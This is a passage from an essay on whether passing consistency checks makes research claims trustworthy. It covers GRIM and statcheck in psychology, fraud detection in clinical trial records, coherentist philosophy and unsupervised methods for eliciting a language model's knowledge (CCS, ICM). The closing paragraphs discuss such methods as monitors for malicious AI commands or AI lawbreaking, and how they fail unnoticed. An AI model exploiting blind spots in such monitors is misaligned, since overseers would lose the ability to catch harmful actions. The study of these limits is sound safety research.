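Other errors appeared only when the team compared the papers. In one paper, 47 of the diners who paid $4 ate at least two slices of pizza and 41 ate at least three, so six ate exactly two. Another paper reported 18. Across both prices, the number who ate exactly two slices was 18 in the first paper and 39 in the second. The first paper had left out 11 diners with incomplete questionnaires, but even if all 11 ate exactly two slices, its total would rise only to 29.

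The team listed about 150 inconsistencies in the four papers. Statcheck found none, mainly because it couldn't read most of the test results, so a reader who had relied on it alone would have thought the papers were fine.

When Van der Zee and colleagues asked for the data, the only reply came from the laboratory's communications specialist, who suggested that they repeat the study instead. The laboratory released its data and new analyses in April 2017, while the team's article was under review. The team found that these left many of the inconsistencies unexplained and introduced new ones.

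The checks showed that readers had no good reason to rely on the four papers, though the checks could not establish how many slices anyone ate or whether people who pay less for pizza enjoy it less. The team did not accuse anyone of inventing data. Their best guess was that a single project had become muddled while the laboratory was dividing it into several papers.

### Inconsistencies as symptoms

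Some defenders of the checks go further and treat a failed check as evidence of errors in parts of the paper that the check can't test. Brown and Heathers say that a reader who finds several impossible numbers is "entitled to question what else might not have been reported accurately".

Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data*, looked for a link between inconsistencies and refusal to share data. An earlier project had asked psychologists for the data behind papers published in 2004. Wicherts and colleagues recalculated the p-values of 1,148 results reported as significant in 49 of those papers and found 49 inconsistencies. The 28 papers whose authors had not shared data contained about half of the results but 36 of the inconsistencies. All seven papers with a gross mismatch were among those 28.

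In 47 of the 49 cases, the printed p-value was too small, which favored the authors. The method explains part of this suspicious-looking pattern. The team collected only results printed as significant, so every gross mismatch they could find had to favor the authors.

Wicherts and colleagues suggest that some authors withhold their data because they fear others will find errors. They also suggest that careful researchers may keep better files, which would make data easier to share and mistakes less likely. Either explanation would fit the symptom argument.

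However, the link did not hold up in a larger sample. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* repeated the study with papers from 2012, using statcheck and removing its false alarms by hand.

| | Papers from 2004 | Papers from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 49 | 286 |
| Significant results checked | 1,148 | 3,175 |
| Inconsistent p-values | 49 (4%) | 197 (6%) |
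| Estimated reduction in inconsistencies when authors shared data | 56% (p = .03) | 17% (p = .43) |
| Papers with a gross mismatch, data shared | 0 of 21 | 7 of 108 |
| Papers with a gross mismatch, data not shared | 7 of 28 | 14 of 178 |

The 2012 sample doesn't rule out a modest link, since its 95% interval runs from 47% fewer inconsistencies among authors who shared data to 31% more. But the replication team analyzed their data in 96 reasonable ways, and only seven gave a significant result. The link also disappeared when they reanalyzed the 2004 papers with statcheck's results instead of the hand-checked ones, which suggests that the original finding depended on a handful of papers.

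They also summarize three large 2017 studies by Nuijten and others, which compared papers with and without open data and journals with different sharing policies. Those studies found no convincing link either, except that ordinary inconsistencies, but not gross ones, differed between a journal that required open data and one that only recommended it.

The symptom argument has better support where it concerns the strength of a paper's evidence. In the 2004 sample, significant p-values averaged .012 in papers without shared data and .008 in the others, so authors who didn't share their data tended to have weaker results. In the 2012 sample, weaker evidence was directly linked to more inconsistencies (p < .001). Estimates from that sample imply that a paper whose significant p-values average .012 would have about 29% more inconsistencies than one of the same length averaging .008. In the 2004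 sample, the link was indistinguishable from chance (p = .47).

But this pattern could also have a cause other than carelessness. When evidence is very strong, authors usually print "p < .001", which often remains true even if they mistype the test statistic. If someone types a *t* of 5.1 instead of 6.1 in a study of 50 people, no check will detect the error. The same slip in a result with *p* = .03 would produce an obvious mismatch. Papers with weak evidence might therefore have more visible errors even if their authors were just as careful.

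A more direct test would check whether papers with inconsistencies are less likely to replicate. Brown and Heathers wonder whether plain mistakes explain some of psychology's failed replications, but they didn't test this, and neither did the two studies in the table. A paper with dozens of impossible numbers deserves little trust, but the evidence doesn't show that one wrong p-value is a good reason to doubt the rest of a paper.

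### Dropping flagged studies from a meta-analysis

Researchers doing a meta-analysis have to decide what to do with studies that fail a consistency check. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies*, a blog post from a three-day hackathon, reports the result of dropping them from a small meta-analysis of whether people behave less ethically when their self-control is depleted. The meta-analysis included eight studies from four papers. Statcheck found inconsistencies in three of the studies, and GRIM found one in a fourth. Removing those four raised the average effect from 0.22 to 0.55.

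Screening raised the average effect in this test, but the true effect is unknown, so the test can't show that the new average is more accurate. Three of the four dropped studies had found an effect in the opposite direction, so removing them was bound to raise the average. Dropping half of such a small set could also change the average a lot even if the choice were random.

Routine exclusion would also be biased against some kinds of study. GRIM can fail a study with small groups but usually not one with large groups. A study that reports forty results has more chances to contain a typo than one that reports four. Nuijten says that about half of psychology papers contain at least one inconsistent p-value, so a strict rule could discard much sound research. It makes more sense to check whether the error affects the number used in the meta-analysis, and to correct it if possible.

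The hackathon team gave up its plan to screen studies on a larger scale because the checks require manual work. Statcheck doesn't show which study in a paper an inconsistency belongs to, and a person has to decide whether GRIM applies to each mean. The team still thinks automated checks could become one part of judging a study's quality.

### Asking for the data

A failed check gives a reader good grounds to ask the authors for an explanation and, if that isn't enough, for the data. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* recommends saying that a mean is impossible if the answers were whole numbers and the sample size is correct. This is more accurate than calling the mean impossible outright, and it shows the authors which facts would answer the complaint.

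Authors often have a duty to reply. Those who publish in the American Psychological Association's journals sign an agreement to share data with people who want to verify their claims. But when researchers asked for the data behind papers from 2004, only 27% of authors complied, and for papers from 2012, 38% did. Some authors respond well. In the GRIM survey, one thanked Brown and Heathers warmly, and another called the experience "a good lesson". Brown (2017) thought another good response was unusual enough to write a blog post about it, *In which science actually self-corrects, for once*.

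A failed check isn't enough to infer fraud. An impossible number may appear because someone changed a mean to get a significant result or because someone forgot to subtract three dropouts from the sample size, and the reader can't tell which from the number alone. Brown and Heathers did not rule out manipulation in the papers they surveyed, but they kept the titles and authors confidential, partly because any of the failures might have an innocent explanation.

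Refusing to share data isn't proof of guilt either. Brown and Heathers warn that a refusal after a failed check will make people speculate about what the data would show. But in the 2012 sample, 8% of the papers without shared data had a gross mismatch, compared with 6% of the others. A reader who gets no answer still has good reason not to rely on the impossible number or any conclusion that depends on it.

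## The view that the underlying data must be seen

People can fake a trial, or ruin one by accident, and still publish a table that passes every consistency check. Some researchers therefore won't trust a trial until someone has examined the data file with one row for each patient. They agree that a failed check reveals a problem, but they think too many bad trials pass.

Levayer and colleagues tested the baseline tables of trials in spine journals, found no sign of widespread fraud, and told readers they could generally assume such trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* replied that although published tables can reveal errors and improbable patterns, nobody should infer from them that fraud is present or absent.

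### What averages hide

Suppose someone invents four patients aged 30, 41, 52 and 65 and pastes them into a file 25 times. The paper reports 100 patients with a mean age of 47.0 and an SD of 13.0, which looks ordinary. Anyone who sorts the file by age will see the copies.

Averages also hide the relations between variables. Babies born later in pregnancy usually weigh more. If someone shuffles the birthweights within each treatment group, this relation disappears but every mean and SD stays the same, so only a reader with the records can tell.

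The documentation for *integrity*, a software package that checks trial records, demonstrates such tests on an altered dataset of 120 premature babies. The package finds two babies with the same sex, mother's age, length of pregnancy and birthweight (1,568 grams). Two babies joined the trial after enrollment closed, one of them 11 days late. Birthweight also lacks the expected relation to length of pregnancy. Another test plots the last digits of measurements, because people who make up numbers tend to favor some digits. The last digits should be spread fairly evenly from 0 to 9 if nobody rounded the measurements.

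Only some of these findings prove an error. Nobody can join a trial that has closed, so at least one of the dates must be wrong, but the two matching babies might be twins. The package also lets its user list days on which enrollment would be surprising, and so flags 25 babies who joined at a weekend. This check makes sense for planned knee surgery, but premature babies can be born on any day, so it isn't surprising that some enrolled at a weekend.

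### Trials submitted to Anaesthesia

The main evidence for demanding records comes from a 2021 study by John Carlisle, the anaesthetist whose analysis of baseline tables helped expose Yoshitaka Fujii. He examined 526 trials submitted to the journal Anaesthesia between 2017 and 2020, using summary tables and, where he had them, individual records. He judged that 73 trials (14%) contained false data and 43 (8%) were fatally flawed, according to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*. He called the fatally flawed ones "zombie trials".

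*Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool* (Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues, 2023) cites Carlisle's well-known comparison. He found false data in 44% of the trials for which he had participant records and in 2% of the others. These percentages imply that he had records for about 150 trials.

The two groups of trials were different, so the gap doesn't show that records make false data 22 times easier to find. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, reanalyzed 209 trials from the last 13 months of the period, when the journal obtained nearly all of its records. It routinely requested them for every trial from the countries that submitted the most and every trial it had provisionally accepted. Bramley and colleagues think the focus on those countries probably raised the share of trials with false data, and they note that the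 judgments were subjective.

Of the 209 trials, 138 had records. These included all 35 trials in which the original investigation had found problems that would have justified retraction if the journal had already published the trial.

A comparison within those 35 trials avoids the question of how the journal chose which trials to ask for records. In 14 of them (40%), the investigation found problems only in the records, so without the records these trials would presumably have passed. The true share may be higher, because some of the false results in the other 21 came to light only when someone reanalyzed the records. The journal's choice of trials therefore probably exaggerated the gap but can't account for all of it.

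Other writers have sometimes overstated Carlisle's findings. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* reports that 26% of the trials were "entirely fabricated". That percentage applies only to trials with records, and a trial can be fatally flawed without being fabricated.

### The ivermectin trials

During the covid pandemic, several meta-analyses suggested that ivermectin, a drug for parasites, greatly reduced covid deaths. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) notes that this conclusion relied on potentially problematic trials, and that better trials later found little or no benefit.

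One of the suspect trials was reported in a preprint by a team led by Ahmed Elgazzar. Jack Lawrence, who was analyzing it for his master's thesis, found the patient file on a server and guessed the access code. According to Cosmos, he noticed patients who had died before the study began. Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin* adds that some records came in groups of four, as if someone had pasted in the same four patients repeatedly. Much of the drug's apparent benefit in meta-analyses disappeared once researchers removed this trial. In another dataset, patients' ages, sexes and medical conditions seemed to repeat in blocks of 18.

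In a 2021 letter to Nature Medicine, Lawrence and four colleagues drew the general lesson that summaries were not enough. The four included Brown and Heathers, who had invented GRIM, and the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz. Meyerowitz-Katz told ScienceAlert that meta-analysis relies almost entirely on trust. Reviewers assume that nobody commits fraud, so they don't look for it, and a meta-analysis can then turn one bad trial into medical advice.

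The letter therefore asks reviewers to request and examine the records of every trial. Its authors would exclude from all meta-analyses any trial whose records are withheld (Medical Xpress, 2021). They think researchers can protect patients' privacy by planning for it early and removing identifying details. They admit that their proposal would change "nearly universally accepted practice over many decades".

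### How well the tools work

Hunter and colleagues built a tool for reviewers who have records. They began with 120 checks from earlier work. Of these, 54 needed only the publication, 48 needed records, and 18 could be done with either but worked better with records. The final tool has 31 checks, 18 of which need records.

To test the tool, a reviewer judged 13 datasets without knowing which had known problems. The reviewer correctly excluded all five bad trials and accepted the other eight. This is encouraging, but a tool that catches only 70% of bad trials would still catch five out of five about one time in six. Journal editors had supplied the five because someone had already found their problems, so the test included none whose problems had gone unnoticed. The reviewer also checked the records before seeing the publications, so the test can't show how many of the five the publications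 alone would have exposed.

Hunter and colleagues also tried the tool on 116 trials in newborn care. It flagged at least one possible problem in 57 of the 73 trials with records (78%), but most of these problems were minor issues or honest errors that the researchers could resolve. The team excluded only three of these trials. They excluded nine of the 43 without records, for reasons that included missing ethics or registration details and a failure to communicate.

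| Trials | With records | Without records |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia, 2017–2020: judged to contain false data | 44% | 2% |
| Anaesthesia, 2019–2020: bad enough to retract | 35 of 138 (25%) | 0 of 71 |
| Newborn care: excluded from the meta-analyses | 3 of 73 (4%) | 9 of 43 (21%) |

The pattern is reversed in newborn care. One likely reason is that the journal chose which authors to ask, whereas the newborn researchers could choose whether to share, and those with something to hide had a reason to refuse. Failing to reply also counted against researchers, so the 21% is partly circular. A better test would have one person judge the same trials twice, first from the publications and then from the records.

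Wilkinson and colleagues' tool, INSPECT-SR, doesn't need records. Its 21 checks cover four areas: retractions and other notices, the conduct of the trial, the text and figures, and the results. One check is whether the means and variances of whole-number data are possible, which GRIM and GRIMMER also test.

Two reviewers should apply the tool separately to every eligible trial and then agree on a judgment. Ideally, at least one knows the medical subject. They rate each area as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. The overall rating should normally be at least as serious as the worst area rating, but no fixed number of failed checks decides it. Reviewers should ask the trial's authors about anything unclear, exclude trials with serious concerns, and test whether trials with some concerns affect the result.

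The 40 people who tried a draft took a median of 45 minutes per trial, and 37 of them thought their judgments were reasonable, though this doesn't measure how accurate the judgments were. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retractions to measure accuracy, because journals don't retract some untrustworthy papers. They are also developing a version for trials with records.

Tools of this kind can exclude far more than 2% of trials without access to any records. *Publishers' Response* describes a screening of 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews (widely used summaries of medical evidence) on pregnancy and childbirth. The screening gave reason to exclude 95 trials (25%), which made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six reviews. But such tools don't rely on internal consistency alone. When a reviewer compares a paper with a public trial registry, the registry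 entry serves as an anchor. And an exclusion doesn't prove that the data were false, since an honest team can forget to register a trial.

### Refusals, delays and invented records

An obvious objection to Lawrence and colleagues is that reviewers often can't get the records. For *Retrieval of Individual Participant Data for Exercise Meta-Analyses*, researchers requested data for 29 studies and received it for eight, after waits of 36 to 179 days. Four authors no longer had the data. A strict rule requiring records would therefore exclude many honest trials. In the newborn-care project, it would have removed all 43 trials without records, although the team had serious concerns about only nine.

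Journals are in a stronger position to obtain records because authors want them to publish the paper. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that Anaesthesia requested records for 68 submitted trials and received them for 59 (87%). In six trials, authors found errors in their own manuscripts after the request, before the journal had pointed any out. This suggests that journals should collect the records before publication. Readers may have little chance of seeing them later, since only 34 of the 209 earlier submissions to Anaesthesia included an offer to make data available.

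Checking the records also takes time. Bramley noted which submissions included enough material to reproduce the results, but lacked the resources to compare the numbers. Even without checking records, two people who each spend 45 minutes on every trial would need 75 hours in total for a review of 50 trials.

Some reviewers compromise by checking the underlying data only when they can get it. In *Misoprostol Versus Oxytocin for the Prevention of Postpartum Haemorrhage*, the team checked trial records where investigators shared them and used the TRACT checklist, which works from publications, for the other trials. They counted a trial as trustworthy if its records passed the check or if it was rated low risk on the checklist.

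Finally, people can invent records as well as averages. Pasting in the same patients repeatedly leaves obvious traces, but a forger who knows the checks can avoid leaving them.

### Why reach grows with disclosure

Checks on records are also internal consistency checks, so the two sides have more in common than this dispute suggests. If a file dates a patient's death before their entry into the trial, a reader can spot the contradiction without visiting the hospital. Sharing the records gives the reader more parts of the claim to compare.

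In a correct paper, the printed summary matches the one calculated from the records. A reader who has only the summary can check whether any possible set of records would produce it. If none would, any records the authors disclose will also fail to match. A reader with both can therefore detect every error that a summary check would detect, as well as errors in the records that disappear in the averages. Disclosing the records can also produce more false alarms, as in the newborn trials, 78% of which had a possible problem.

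Even the full records may not reveal a consistent error. In the Johns Hopkins trial, the groups were already reversed in the prepared file, so it agreed with the published table. But if the team had also released the original file and its key to the group codes, a reader could have compared the two files patient by patient and seen that every patient's group had been switched.

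## The view that coherence is evidence of truth

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that passing consistency checks can count in a claim's favor, because when many statements fit together, the best explanation may be that they are true. Still, a paper that passes every check may be wrong, as the Johns Hopkins trial was.

People who treat coherence as evidence of truth usually mean more by it than consistency. "John was at the crime scene" and "copper conducts electricity" are consistent, but neither makes the other more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson, gives an example of coherence: John was at the scene of a robbery, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he put a large sum in the bank the next day. These statements support one another, so they are coherent as well as consistent.

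C. I. Lewis, an American philosopher, called a set of reports "congruent" if each becomes more probable when all the others are true. In 1946 he discussed witnesses whose testimonies agree. Each may be too weak to support a verdict alone, but together they can be enough. Laurence BonJour went further in 1985 and held that a whole system of beliefs is justified if it is coherent enough. Consistency is only the first of his five criteria for coherence, which also include the number and strength of the connections between beliefs.

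### Two witnesses and ten suspects

Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects, and two witnesses each name one of them. Each witness is right 30% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the nine innocent people. If they work independently, both are right 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Both are wrong 49% of the time, but they name the same innocent person in only one-ninth of those cases, or 5.4% of the time overall. So they agree 14.4% of the time, and when they do, they are right 62% of the time (9 / 14.4).

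The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Witnesses who name the same suspect | Probability that the suspect is guilty |
|---|---|
| One witness, right 30% of the time | 30% |
| Two independent witnesses, each right 30% of the time | 62% |
| Three independent witnesses, each right 30% of the time | 86% |
| Two, with a 10% chance that the second copied the first | 48% |
| Two, with a 50% chance that the second copied the first | 34% |
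| Two, when the second certainly copied the first | 30% |
| Two independent witnesses, each right 10% of the time (chance) | 10% |
| Two independent witnesses, each right 5% of the time | 2% |

Two witnesses' agreement on a suspect adds no evidence if one copied the other or if both are only guessing. If they are worse than chance, their agreement makes the suspect less likely to be guilty.

A shared prejudice can be as bad as copying. Suppose one suspect, Smith, is a well-known burglar, and mistaken witnesses always name him when he is innocent. Both witnesses name him 9% of the time if he is guilty and 49% of the time if he is innocent. If both name him, the chance he is guilty is only 2%, even though the witnesses never spoke to each other.

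The numbers in a published paper are mostly not independent, because they all come from the same data file. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the conclusion is true.

Passing a consistency check is some evidence that a paper's conclusion is correct, and it is stronger evidence when the check catches more of the wrong conclusions. Suppose 80% of papers in a field have correct conclusions, and all of those pass the check. If the check catches one in ten of the wrong conclusions, a pass raises the probability that a paper is right from 80% to 82%. If it catches half of them, a pass raises the probability to 89%.

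### What coherence alone can't do

Philosophers have two old objections to coherentism. The isolation objection is that beliefs can fit together perfectly without any connection to the world. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs, there may be an equally coherent set that contradicts it. The two versions of the Johns Hopkins table are an example.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield added an argument from probability in 1994. Suppose a detective has the three statements about John and adds a fourth, that John committed the robbery. The fourth statement ties the others together, so the set becomes more coherent. But the four statements can't be more likely to all be true than the original three, so the set also becomes less probable.

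Defenders replied that people usually care about the separate statements, not the whole set. If the detective learned that John was the robber, he would have more reason to think John was at the scene. This is fair, but it depends on the detective learning something new, because inventing a fourth statement that fits doesn't make the other three more likely.

The critics' strongest results concern degrees of coherence. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are equally good and the sets are equally probable beforehand. Olsson proved a similar theorem.

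To illustrate the difficulty, suppose two towns each have a robbery with ten equally likely suspects. Each town has three independent witnesses. One reports that the robber was tall, another that the robber had a beard, and the third that the robber walked with a limp. Only one suspect in each town has all three features. In the first town, another suspect has two of them and the other eight have none. In the second town, four other suspects have one feature each and the other five have none. The table gives the probability that all three reports are true.

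| How often witnesses report a feature | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time if the robber has it, 8% if not | 90% | 96% |
| 80% of the time if the robber has it, 40% if not | 40% | 38% |

The reports in the second town are more likely to be true than those in the first if the witnesses are good, and less likely if the witnesses are poor. A measure of coherence depends only on the content of the reports and how the features are spread among the suspects, so it ranks the towns in the same order in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

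Most coherentists accept that some beliefs, such as those based on observation, must begin with a little credibility, which coherence then increases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this position "weak foundationalism". Agreement can make a claim probable even when each source has little credibility. If ten independent witnesses are each right only 15% of the time but all name the same suspect, the probability that he is guilty is 92%.

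BonJour hoped that coherence could justify beliefs that start with no credibility at all. The table of witnesses seems to rule this out, since two guessers who agree leave the probability at 10%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that both witnesses are always right, and otherwise both are always wrong. Each one alone is then right 10% of the time, no better than chance, yet their agreement raises the probability to 50%. This works only because we assumed that the witnesses are good or bad together, which we can't establish from their testimony.

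Agreement between sources is evidence of truth under certain conditions, usually that the sources are at least partly independent and that each is somewhat credible on its own. Anyone who treats a coherent story as probably true is relying on these conditions, whether or not they have checked them.

### Weighting forecasters by their coherence

Making forecasts coherent can improve them even if nobody knows who the best forecasters are. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and a 40% chance of no rain, the probabilities add up to 110%. The nearest pair that adds up to 100% is 65% and 35%, and it is more accurate whether or not it rains. The sum of the squared errors falls by only 0.005, from 0.25 to 0.245 if it rains and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it stays dry.

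Comparing how coherent different people are can bring a larger gain. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked forecasters for extra probabilities on related questions. They adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent and gave more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. In two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

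Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, adjusted analysts' probabilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. The average error fell by 61%. Averaging usually reduces error even without the adjustment, so the whole 61% can't be attributed to coherence.

The weights help only if coherent people also tend to know more or think more carefully. This is plausible for people who are trying to answer well, but there are exceptions. A forecaster who gives rain a 5% chance and no rain a 95% chance is perfectly coherent, and would get full weight even if rain were almost certain.

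### Looking for consistency inside a language model

When nobody can grade a language model's answers, some AI researchers hope to use coherence to find out what the model has learned. A model may repeat a common misconception because it learned to imitate people, even if it has also learned the correct answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for the answer in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

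CCS writes each yes/no question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both versions. CCS then subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" versions from those of each "yes" version, and does the same for the "no" versions, so that the final word has less influence. Finally, it trains a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a probability that the statement is true.

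The training uses no correct answers. Let *p*⁺ be the probability the probe gives to the "yes" version and *p*⁻ the probability it gives to the "no" version. For each question, CCS tries to minimize

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²,

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. By itself, it would allow the probe to answer 50% to everything, so the second term penalizes a probe that doesn't give one of the versions a probability near zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

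Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance the two answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead a model called UnifiedQA by showing it examples with wrong answers, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%.

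However, swapping truth and falsehood doesn't change the loss, so a probe that gives every true statement a probability of 0 and every false one a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues scored the answers both ways and reported the higher accuracy, which required knowing the correct answers. They suggested that compound statements containing "and" could show which way round the probe was without an answer key.

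### Other features are consistent too

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy the consistency conditions used by Burns and colleagues. Burns and colleagues had thought that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy them.

A probe could base its probabilities on whether a question has an even number of letters. If the number is even, the probe gives the "yes" version a probability of 1 and the "no" version 0. If it is odd, the probe does the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible, even though the probe only counts letters. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe can be changed to give any answers without changing its loss.

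These theorems show that bad probes exist, not that training will find them. A simple probe may be unable to count letters, for instance. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In several of them, the probe had to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes had learned to detect the added word instead, some with 100% accuracy.

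A more realistic experiment added the opinion of a character named Alice, whom the text described as an expert. Her opinion was random, but the probes predicted it instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, Alice deliberately misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer when classifying new texts about companies. They classified other texts well, so a test on those would not have revealed the problem.

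Farquhar and colleagues can't be sure that any probe detected Alice's beliefs. In the review experiment, the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. But neither her belief nor the repeated word shows whether the review is positive.

They also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most and doesn't use the consistency between yes and no answers. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Scott Emmons had already calculated from the original results that a PCA method was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. The consistency condition therefore seems to have contributed little to CCS's performance. Both methods find the most prominent feature in the data, which is sometimes whether a statement is true.

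Adding more consistency conditions might exclude Banana and Shed, but Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist because representing many people's beliefs helps a model predict internet text. The beliefs of a political party or a conspiracy theorist can also be consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead proposes grouping similar activations and adjusting each group separately to reduce the effect of distracting features.

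### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a stronger form of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a set of claims as true or false and looks for labels that predict one another. This is close to Lewis's idea of congruence, in which all the other reports together support each one. ICM tries to maximize the score

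*α* × (sum of log *P*(each label, given all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions),

where the language model supplies the probabilities and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. For example, the claims might be "lying is more harmless than honesty", "cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code", and the reverse of each. Contradictory claims can't both be true, which leaves several possible sets of labels. The model finds "honesty is more harmless" easier to predict from "correct code is more harmless" than from its opposite, so the sensible labels get a high score.

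Trying every set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a claim and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels. It fixes any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Sometimes it keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on. This helps it recover from a bad start.

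Wen and colleagues then trained models on these labels and compared them with models trained on correct or human labels. In GSM8K, the model judges whether solutions to school math problems are right. TruthfulQA contains common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the model picks the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers, and in the final task it picks which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Correct or human labels |
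|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Author's gender | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

People were right only 60% of the time on the gender task, so ICM can do better than the people who would otherwise write the labels. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the chatbot scored about as well as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding.

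"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also describes a task that ICM should fail. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but didn't tell the model. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favored mentioning the sun.

### Where the credibility comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of the joint probability the model assigns to them, which is found by multiplying the probability of the first answer by that of the second given the first, and so on. If the model learned from text that reflects the truth about some subject, coherent answers about that subject will tend to be true. They write that the supervision is "already embedded in the pretrained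 prior", which is what the model learned from its original training text.

Their main theorem covers a learner that has some correct labels and uses coherence to choose among the many ways to extend them. The best model is the one whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that produces the correct answers, because it gives the strongest worst-case guarantee of accuracy. The theorem applies only when the learner has at least a few correct labels, and there is still only a conjecture about when coherence works without any.

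This is a mathematical version of the weak foundationalist's answer. The labels have some credibility because knowledgeable people wrote much of the training text. Qiu and colleagues themselves compare their method to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree.

But the theory gives no reason to expect the labels to be independent. One model supplies all the probabilities, so a mistake that was common in its training text can affect thousands of labels. Those labels would then agree for the same reason that the mistaken witnesses agreed on Smith.

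### Tests of where these methods fail

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of ICM's success came from coherence. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between asking it directly and showing it many correctly labeled examples. Random labels can't teach the model which claims are true, but they show it what the task looks like. Reusing the model's own answers as examples and removing contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. A high ICM score on these tasks is therefore weaker evidence that coherence tracks truth than it seems.

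Wen and colleagues describe their rule for TruthfulQA as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava and colleagues also report that the rule actually used the answer key, requiring answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. The rule required the same label for all four, so a model that knew Rome was a capital could label the other three correctly without knowing anything about them.

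When the team ran the published ICM code, they couldn't reproduce its results on the two tasks they tried. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing. The original authors confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers reported similar trouble. Stopping the search when accuracy peaks would not be a fair solution, because a user without correct answers can't tell when that happens.

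In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and related methods on harder data. ICM took too much compute to run, so they reused the model's own answers instead. They tested versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024, and newer models might do better.

In one test, researchers added a character's random opinion to math problems, much as Farquhar and colleagues had done with Alice. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense of a solution by less than 2, presumably because these features are less prominent to the model. The researchers also tested whether the methods could tell if statements by politicians and others were factually correct. Nearly every method gave labels that matched the speaker's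 politics more closely than the facts.

Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing almost only safe ones, as would be likely in real use. They measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence of commands as more suspicious than a safe one, where guessing scores 50%. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only one method scored above 75%. It had learned from correct answers to an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, and it scored 87% with the bigger model but only 67% with the smaller one.

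The methods were also overconfident on questions with no correct answer, assigning about as much confidence to political opinions as to solutions to math problems. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably, and the grouping method from *Cluster-norm* didn't change the overall results.

Canavan and colleagues could see these failures only because they had the correct answers. Someone who used such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people can't notice would have no answers to compare with. The labels might be consistent with one another but reflect something other than lawbreaking, and the user might not find out until after the method had missed a serious crime.

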